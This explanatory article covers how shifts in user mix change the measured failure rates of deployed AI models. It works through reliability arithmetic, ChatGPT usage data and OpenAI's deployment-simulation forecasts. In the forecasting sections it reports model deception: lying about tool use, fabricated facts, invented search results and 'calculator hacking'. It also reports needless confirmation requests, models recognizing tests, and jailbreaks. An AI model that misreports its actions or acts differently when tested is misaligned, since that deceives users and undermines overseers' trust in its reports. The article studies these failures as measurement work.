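# Operational Profile Drift and Changing Failure Rates in Deployed AI Models

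## Failure rates and the way a system is used

The failure rate of a deployed AI model is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as wrong answers per hundred questions or crashes per million miles. It depends both on the model and on its users, including what they want from it and which attacks any hostile users know. A chatbot that answers cooking questions well and tax questions badly will fail more often in tax season, even though nobody has changed it. Reliability engineers call a system's pattern of use its operational profile. When the profile drifts, a failure rate measured last year may no longer be accurate for the same model.

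John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced the operational profile with two colleagues in a 1987 book on software reliability. Musa (1996) later explained in *The Operational Profile* that they wanted tests to resemble real use as closely as possible, so that reliability measurements would be realistic too.

### Failure, exposure and profile

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives the basic definitions. It divides a program's operation into runs, each of which turns a set of inputs into outputs. A failure occurs when the outputs of a run do not conform to the requirements, and a fault is the defect in the code that causes the failure. The operational profile specifies the inputs and their relative frequencies. For a system with many purposes, it amounts to a list of the kinds of use and each kind's share of all use.

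A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they are counted. Musa and Ackerman measured exposure in processor time, because software that never runs never fails. Other units often fit better. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) suggests "natural" units such as telephone calls, queries or API calls. It sets a target of 100 failures per million calls for a call-forwarding product, excluding failures of the telephone network, hardware and operating system that the product relies on. For a language model, the unit might be a response, a conversation, a token or an hour of service, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026). The same change in use can affect the rates for these units differently. If conversations double in length while the failure rate per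 response stays the same, the failure rate per conversation roughly doubles.

The measured failure rate also depends on how one decides what counts as a failure. Zhao calls this procedure the oracle and treats it as a separate source of change. Human raters disagree with each other, and language models used as judges have biases, such as favoring longer answers. A stricter rubric can raise the measured failure rate even when the service's behavior hasn't changed.

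Code does not wear out, and a fixed program with a given fault fails on the same inputs every time. Its failures are uncertain because the assessor doesn't know which inputs will arrive or which ones trigger a fault. The failure rate depends far more on how often users trigger the faults than on how many faults there are. Zhao illustrates this with the engineer Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

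In Musa and Ackerman's simplest model, failures accumulate in proportion to exposure, so the failure rate is constant. They state that the model applies only if both the software and its operational profile remain unchanged, as with the firmware inside a computer terminal. In their two models for software under repair, the rate falls as engineers fix faults, but the profile is still assumed to stay fixed. A failure rate is stationary if it does not change over the period of interest. Freezing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, keeps the software fixed but not its operational profile, so it does not guarantee a stationary rate.

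### The rate as a weighted sum

Both halves appear in one formula. Divide all use into kinds, and label them k. At time t, let wₖ(t) be the share of use that falls in kind k, and pₖ(t) the failure rate within that kind. The shares add up to 1, and

overall rate at time t = Σₖ wₖ(t) × pₖ(t)

where Σₖ means "add up over all kinds of use". In the classical version for deterministic software, every possible input is its own kind and each p is either 0 or 1. Coarser divisions are more practical. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, cut a classifier's input space into small cells and weighted the robustness of each cell by how much use it receives.

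For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested how much the weights matter. They used two sets of reading-comprehension questions: BoolQ, which asks for yes or no, and RACE-H, a multiple-choice set at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 90% and 84%. They then varied the assumed share of RACE-H questions and touched nothing else. Putting their accuracies into the formula gives these failure rates:

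| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The two models have similar failure rates at the top of the table, but at the bottom one fails almost three times as often as the other. The shares are illustrative, since nobody measured how often real users ask each kind of question, but the arithmetic holds for any mix. The more a model's failure rate differs between kinds of question, the more a change in shares can move its overall rate. If the model fails equally often on every kind, the overall rate stays the same.

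### Three ways for the rate to move

Shifts in these shares tend to raise the failure rate more than the table suggests, because developers prepare for the use they expect. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, argued that an old reliability estimate will probably be too optimistic once use has changed, because testers test most thoroughly where they expect the most use, and any departure from that pattern leads users to less tested parts of the software.

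In a classroom example from Musa and Williams, a program has two operations, A with 90% of the use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours to fix them at one an hour. Splitting the time evenly leaves five faults in each operation, for an average of 5 when weighted by use. Spending nine hours on A and one on B leaves one fault in A and nine in B, for a much better weighted average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If we extend the example by swapping the two operations' shares of use, the evenly tested program still scores 5, but the one tuned to the old profile scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so the allocation that was better before the swap is now worse.

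Wohlin's example is a small invented telephone system that its makers have certified to run for an average of 50 time units between failures. He simulated its use under a new profile, with an estimate of eight remaining faults. Seven of them caused failures, six after intervals shorter than 50 units, so the certificate no longer held even though the code hadn't changed. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a similar problem in a real industrial system at Bell Labs, and attributes the gap between the reliability its engineers expected and the reliability they measured in beta testing to differences in operational profile.

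A new kind of use can also appear, as when a text chatbot starts to accept images. In the formula, its share rises from zero and multiplies a failure rate that nobody has measured in operation. Earlier records don't help estimate that rate, however long they are. Wohlin considered new kinds of use ordinary in telephone exchanges, which have long lives and a continually changing set of services.

Finally, a change in how people use a system can alter the failure rate within a single kind of use. Suppose that a steady 1% of requests to a chatbot are for content that its safeguards should block. If a new jailbreak (a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce such content) starts to circulate, more of those requests succeed, and the failure rate among them rises. The rate within a kind of use can also change without hostile users, if people start to phrase their requests differently. Zhao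 cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, though this doesn't measure how often real users adopt the bad formats.

The line between this route and a shift in shares depends on how the analyst divides requests into kinds. An analyst who treats "requests with the new jailbreak" as a separate kind will record the same event as a change in shares. The overall failure rate is the same either way, but the explanation differs, so the analyst has to use the same division when comparing two dates. Model updates also change failure rates. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave roughly 68% fewer responses with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's own tests. The cases that follow, however, concentrate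 on changes in use.

### Few failures, or none

Serious failures are usually rare, and small counts jump about even when the rate behind them is steady. The standard tool for such counts is the Poisson model, which Musa and Ackerman adopted for software because it already described things like calls arriving at a switchboard. Its central relation is

expected count = rate × exposure

and if the expected count is m, the probability of seeing exactly n failures is e⁻ᵐ mⁿ / n!. Where the rate changes over time, m is the sum of rate × exposure over short stretches within which the rate hardly moves.

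Suppose a service has a constant rate that averages four incidents a month. The formula gives about a 9% chance of a month with one incident or none, and about an 11% chance of a month with seven or more. Chance alone produces months like these fairly often, so a manager who sees one incident in May and seven in June could easily conclude that something has gone wrong when it may not have.

Because of this scatter, a careful assessor reports an upper bound along with the estimate. A 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing a count as low as the observed one. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. If an assessor repeatedly computes such bounds on data that fit the model, at most 5% of them will fall below the true rate in the long run. The true rate may be far below the bound, which is not meant as a best guess.

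With no failures at all the calculation takes one line. At rate λ, the chance of zero failures in n units of exposure is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Medicine knows this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it for n above 30. A thousand conversations without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 per thousand. A single failure in the same thousand would raise the bound to about 4.7 per thousand. (Some textbooks give 3.7/n for zero failures, because they use a two-sided interval that leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.)

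The rule is easy to misuse because it requires independent observations, and conversations often are not independent. The same user may come back, or an outage may affect many people at once. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials, in which case the bound is too low.

The bound also applies only to the profile under which the n units accrued. If 6,000 conversations produce no failures, the bound is 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. If 60 of those conversations, or 1%, concerned doses of medicine, the bound for dose questions alone is 3/60, or 1 in 20. If such questions grow to 20% of use, they could contribute an overall failure rate of 0.2 × 1/20, or 1 in 100, which is twenty times the original bound but still consistent with the record. The true rate may well be much lower, but the 6,000 conversations cannot establish that, because only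 60 of them were about doses.

### Rising counts and rising rates

Public evidence about AI failures often consists of incident counts without a measure of how much the systems were used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and human editors review each submission. Nobody knows how much AI was used in either year. If use grew by more than 55%, recorded incidents per unit of use fell. The counts also depend on media coverage. TIME reported that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents.

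OpenAI's figures allow a rough attempt at dividing a count of reports by usage. The company reports child sexual abuse material and child endangerment on its platforms to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It filed 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. The reports concern what users did, so they are not a count of model failures, and one user or image can generate several reports. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the numbers of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI has disclosed, including 500 million at the end of March 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Dividing the reports by these numbers gives about 150 per million weekly users in the earlier period and at most 141 in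 the later one, so the rate fell slightly even though the count rose.

It is uncertain whether the ratio fell at all. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and about 700 million by July, so the earlier ratio could be anywhere from 107 to 188, depending on which user count represents the half-year. Weekly users are also a poor measure of exposure, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using the product more often over time. The number of reports can also grow for unrelated reasons. OpenAI's explanation for an earlier jump, as relayed by TechStory, included more users, new features for uploading images, and heavy investment in reviewing and acting on reports. More users increase exposure, and image uploads add a new kind of use with its own rate. Extra reviewing capacity changes neither exposure nor the kind of use, but it detects more of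 the existing cases.

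## ChatGPT's changing user base

OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT's users show how far an operational profile can move in a few years. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the company's internal records, reports 100 million weekly users after one year and almost 350 million after two. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

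### Users and purposes up to mid-2025

To find out what people used ChatGPT for, Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no person had to read them. The researchers checked the model's classifications against human judgments on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The sample covers only consumer plans and excludes users who were under 18, logged out, or opted out of model training, as well as deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts. These gaps matter little for a study of economic value, but a safety analyst would especially want data on minors and banned users.

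The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages grew from 213 million a day to 716 million, while other messages grew from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% in the year from July 2024, and technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to about 5%. Searches for information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features.

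In the first months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of weekly users whose first names suggest a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 only 48% did. Among people who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. Between May 2024 and May 2025, adoption grew especially fast in countries with a GDP per person of roughly $10,000 to $40,000.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute the fall in the share of work messages mainly to existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, although people who signed up later also had a higher share of non-work messages. The work share among people who had joined by mid-2024 tracked the share among all users very closely, so an analyst who monitored only who was using ChatGPT would have missed most of the change in what they used it for. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages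 a day than they did at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, though the second figure is cumulative and could only go up.

### The figures for 2026

OpenAI now releases usage data regularly under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on plans that individuals generally manage themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the underlying files, which rest on a million messages a month from adults. The first and last months compare as follows:

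| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The Signals series should not be joined to the earlier one from Chatterji and colleagues, because it starts at a higher level. Signals puts the work share at 51.6% in July 2024, while the paper puts it at 47% a month earlier. Both use the same classifier instructions, so the gap probably comes from the sampling or from the model that applied them. Joining the two series would give the false impression that the work share recovered from 27% in June 2025, the paper's figure, to 32.2% in September 2026,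 the Signals figure.

OpenAI's June 2026 figures show that since July 2023, ChatGPT has grown fastest in relative terms in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a rising share of messages in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

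People in different countries also use ChatGPT for different purposes. Another paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness is a leading personal use in all four. Nigerians also often use ChatGPT for creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis for religious questions and translation between Urdu and English, and Brazilians for self-reflection. Growth in these countries therefore changes the mix of subjects and languages in ChatGPT's conversations.

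### Sensitive conversations

A small part of this use involves people in serious distress, for whom a bad answer can do great harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common such conversations were. It also estimated how much an update to GPT-5, the default model, had reduced undesired responses compared with the August 15, 2025 version. Undesired responses are those that do not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations.

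| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% |

The first reduction applies to challenging mental health conversations in general. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people fall into more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together.

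The shares of users and messages describe the operational profile, while the reductions describe relative changes in failure rates within a kind of use. OpenAI didn't give the absolute rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. After a 65% reduction, the number of undesired responses would return to its old level if there were about 2.9 (1/0.35) times as many sensitive conversations. Weekly users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion, a factor of only 1.5. Had everything else stayed the same, there would still be about half as many undesired responses as before the update.

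OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved and users' behavior changed. Rare events are hard to count because even a good classifier produces false alarms. Suppose that 15 users in 10,000 really show signs of suicidal planning and that a classifier catches 12 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, or about 10 people, the measured share is 0.22%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.2%, the measured share becomes 0.32%, even though the users have not changed. People also disagree about these cases, and the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

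OpenAI also tested the models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, which it picked because models tend to fail on them. The updated GPT-5 complied with the guidelines 92% of the time, and its predecessor 27%. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The relative improvement also differed, with undesired responses falling by 89% on the tests (from 73% to 8%) and by 65% in real traffic. The mix of conversations and the grading method could both contribute to the difference.

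Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, criticized the company for publishing its shares "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reported. Without earlier figures, outsiders could not tell whether the problem was growing. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* gave a new user count but no new shares. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but that figure does not measure how often such conversations occur. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's statement that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in simulated conversations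 about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

Meanwhile, people have applied the old percentages to the larger user base. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, multiplied 0.15%, the earlier share of users showing signs of suicidal planning, by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. That assumes that the roughly 100 million added users show these signs as often as the earlier users did, and that the earlier users have not changed, so the real number could be higher or lower.

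### When every group gets safer and the total gets worse

A changing user base can hide an improvement in the model, or make a worse model look better. Consider a hypothetical service with two groups of users. Group A accounts for 90% of conversations and has 1 failure per million. Group B accounts for 10% and has 10 per million. The developer then improves the model, and the rates fall to 0.8 and 8. Over the same period group B grows to 40% of use, leaving 60% for group A. The overall rates are

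before: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per million

after: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.68 per million

The failure rate has fallen by 20% in both groups, but the overall rate has almost doubled because the group with the higher rate now accounts for a much larger share of use.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for splitting such a difference into two parts. The mix effect is each group's change in share multiplied by the average of its old and new rates, added up over the groups. The rate effect is each group's change in rate multiplied by the average of its old and new shares. Here the average rates are 0.9 and 9, and the average shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so

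mix effect = (0.6 − 0.9) × 0.9 + (0.4 − 0.1) × 9 = −0.27 + 2.70 = +2.43

rate effect = (0.8 − 1) × 0.75 + (8 − 10) × 0.25 = −0.15 − 0.50 = −0.65

Together they give the observed rise of 1.78. The −0.65 is the relevant figure for an engineer judging whether the update helped, while someone planning for a crisis team's caseload needs to multiply the full 3.68 by the number of conversations.

The averaging is a convention. If we weight the change in shares by the old rates, the mix effect is 2.70 and the rate effect is −0.92. If we use the new rates, they are 2.16 and −0.38. Kitagawa's figures are exactly halfway between these. The results differ because the improvement in group B has a larger effect on the overall rate once group B is larger, and there is no single correct way to divide that joint effect between mix and rate.

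### Reweighting an old record

The decomposition needs failure rates from both dates. Often an assessor has only an old record of failures and some knowledge of current use. Reweighting combines them by multiplying each group's old failure rate by its current share:

reweighted rate = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 per million

The reweighted figure is what the overall rate would be today if the rate within each group had stayed the same. In the example it is too high, because the developer has improved the model, but it is closer to the true 3.68 than the old overall rate of 1.9 is. If the model had become worse within each group, the reweighted figure would have been too low.

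Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the growing group was small in the old record. Suppose that record has 10 million conversations, with 9 failures in group A and 10 in group B. One more failure in group B would raise the old overall rate by 0.1 per million but the reweighted rate by 0.4. The standard error, which measures likely chance error, rises from about 0.4 to about 1.3 per million.

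The problem is worse when the analyst can't see the groups that matter. Suppose the data separate only work from other use, and other use has 2 failures per million. Casual chat makes up 90% of that other use and has a rate of 1, while people in distress account for the remaining 10% and have a rate of 11. If people in distress come to make up 20% of other use, the failure rate for other use rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Reweighting leaves the estimate unchanged because the split between work and other use is still the same.

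The method fails in a similar way when the same people start to behave differently. ChatGPT's shift away from work happened mostly among existing users, so an analyst who had grouped people by sign-up date, age or country and reweighted for the newcomers would have missed much of it. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei describes a version of this that bears directly on safety, in which people start using a chatbot for other things and gradually drift into talking to it about their lives (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). Grouping conversations by purpose would catch some of that drift if the classifier recognized it. Even then, people might have longer conversations about the same problems, or confide more, and the old failure rate for that purpose would no longer apply.

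### The missing data for ChatGPT

Splitting a change in ChatGPT's failure rate into mix and rate effects would require each group's share of use and its failure rate at two dates, with the same groups and definition of failure throughout. OpenAI publishes monthly usage shares by topic, age group, work or non-work use, and typically masculine or feminine names, but not matching failure rates. OpenAI's guide to the first Signals release lists 16 data files, all of which contain usage shares or rankings. According to Rijo, the 24 files in the October 2026 release also break usage down by country, subscription plan and other categories. The October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations are worldwide totals with no breakdown by user group, and they give reductions in undesired responses without the rates before or after. OpenAI has published production rates for some other kinds of misbehavior,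 but those cannot substitute for the missing rates in sensitive conversations.

Even the usage shares exclude minors. In its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, OpenAI said they used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Since August, the company has been moving teenagers to a separate version with its own limits on sensitive topics, so a failure rate measured among adults would be a poor estimate of the rate among teenagers.

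Chatterji and colleagues provide the closest thing to a failure rate for each kind of use. They had a model judge from each user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. For images and other media, there were 1.7 good reactions for every bad one, so 37% of the clear reactions were bad. The figure was 27% for technical help and below 13% for self-expression, which includes personal reflection and role-play. These are averages over about a year, so they don't show whether the rates changed. They also measure satisfaction, which is quite different from safety, since a user may be very satisfied with an answer that confirms a delusion.

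Estimating the missing rates would take far more data than estimating the usage shares. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a monthly sample of a million contains about 100 of them, or an average of 17 for each of the six age groups in Signals. If the model answered one in twenty of these badly, the sample would contain about five failures a month across all six groups. OpenAI could classify more messages or combine several months, though the users may have changed over that time.

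## Old conversations as predictors of current failure rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried predicting a new model's failure rates by having it answer a sample of old conversations. This is the reverse of reweighting, which combines an old model's failure rates with new shares of use. OpenAI does not need to sort users into groups because it has the conversations themselves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the failure rates measured after three releases of GPT-5-series models.

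### Replaying a conversation

The researchers start with ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, after removing details that identify the user. They pick a user message at random and cut the conversation off after it. The new model then writes the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, got an answer and asked a follow-up question. GPT-5.4 would see both questions and GPT-5.2's answer, then write its own reply to the follow-up.

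An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already listed, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) marks each reply as a failure or not, and the share of failures is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Real conversations also help because models can often recognize a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled almost all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

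The weighted sum shows what the method assumes. With the sums running over all kinds of use,

previous model's rate = Σ old share × old rate

simulated rate = Σ old share × new rate

rate after release = Σ new share × new rate

A perfect simulation gives the right answer if people use the new model as they used the old one. If they don't, it can be less accurate than assuming the failure rate will stay the same. In the earlier example with two groups of users, a simulation on the old conversations would have given 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.52 failures per million, down from 1.9. The actual rate rose to 3.68 because the riskier group had grown, so the old figure of 1.9 would have been closer.

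### The study

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 7, 2025 to March 26, 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and use of ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (the coding product) and the API (the interface for other companies' software). The measured rates therefore cover a large part of ChatGPT's use, but not all of it.

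The grader looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover deception and related behavior, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to be working in the background.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, even though the model was already in use.

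OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, had earlier estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast for harassment was 36.5, which was less accurate, since the rate measured after release was 63.4.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

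Across the three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, those in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. OpenAI's existing tests, built from real prompts that had made earlier models fail, were right about only 7 of the 13. Three of their six misses were on extremism, where none of the models failed on any test prompt, so the tests could not predict a direction. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the tests 9 times, little better than chance.

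The results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were. These are seven of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
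| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first four rows, the forecast was closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate was. In the last three, assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been more accurate than the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested that assumption of constant rates across all 20 categories. They had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat it on average. The simulation came closer in 11 categories, but its average score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures, was slightly worse. The team then reversed the signs of the categories' score differences in every possible combination, and about 66% of the combinations favored the simulation at least as much as the actual result did (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20),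 but the team had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The two methods also had typical errors of about the same size. The median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from the rates in the paper, was 1.47× for the simulation and 1.53× for using the previous model's rate as the prediction. The average score depends heavily on a few categories, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have almost the same average.

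The simulation came closer than the previous rate to the new rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other nine. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a decision about release. That is reasonable, but the comparison favors the simulation. The error of a no-change forecast is the size of the change, so picking the categories that changed most also picks the ones where that forecast did worst. Before release, nobody knows which categories those will be. On this evidence, the simulation is useful as a warning of large changes, but a developer that already has last month's measured rate has little reason to discard that rate.

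### Calculator hacking and rare failures

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. Their automated audit found the behavior in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common failure.

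The simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The prediction would have been a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Chance can't explain an error this large. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, about three replies were flagged, compared with the 70 or so expected at the measured rate.

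The method can miss much rarer failures by chance. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages. If a sample of that size contains no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.5 per 100,000 for the failure rate. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, which is why OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for such risks.

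### Separating changed use from simulation faults

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people used it differently from GPT-5.2, or because the simulation failed to reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT actually runs. Once GPT-5.4 had been released, Williams and colleagues could tell these apart by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. That gives three rates for the same model:

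- A: GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment (the forecast).
- B: GPT-5.4 replays conversations from its own deployment.
- C: GPT-5.4's replies in real use.

The overall error then splits into two factors:

C / A = (B / A) × (C / B)

A and B use the same model and simulation, so B/A measures the effect of changing the conversations. B and C use the same model and conversations, so C/B measures faults in the simulation. If A is 10 per 100,000, B is 20 and C is 30, the changed conversations account for a factor of 2 and the simulation's faults for a factor of 1.5. The two errors can also cancel. If C were 10, the forecast would look perfect even though each error was a factor of 2.

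For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The total error for calculator hacking was about 21×, so the simulation's faults must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem it has since fixed.

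The 2.5× figure is one of the few published measurements of how much an unchanged language model's failure rates can shift when its conversations change. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 ones from March 12 to 26, so they are only 6 to 15 weeks apart. A 2.5× increase would still invalidate a safety claim that allowed only for the rate to double.

The figure reflects more than changed use. Each deployment's conversations contain earlier replies from its own model, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so a difference between A and B can come from those replies as well as from what users wanted. Chance adds to the differences in rare categories. The simulation may also have hidden some effects of changed use. For example, if it suppressed calculator hacking in both replays, it could not show whether people had started to ask more of the questions that provoke it.

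Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about what happens when a model gains major new abilities. New tools, world events and seasonal habits can also make old conversations poor predictors. Each replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

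### Later uses of the method

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the simulated rates of forbidden content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2.

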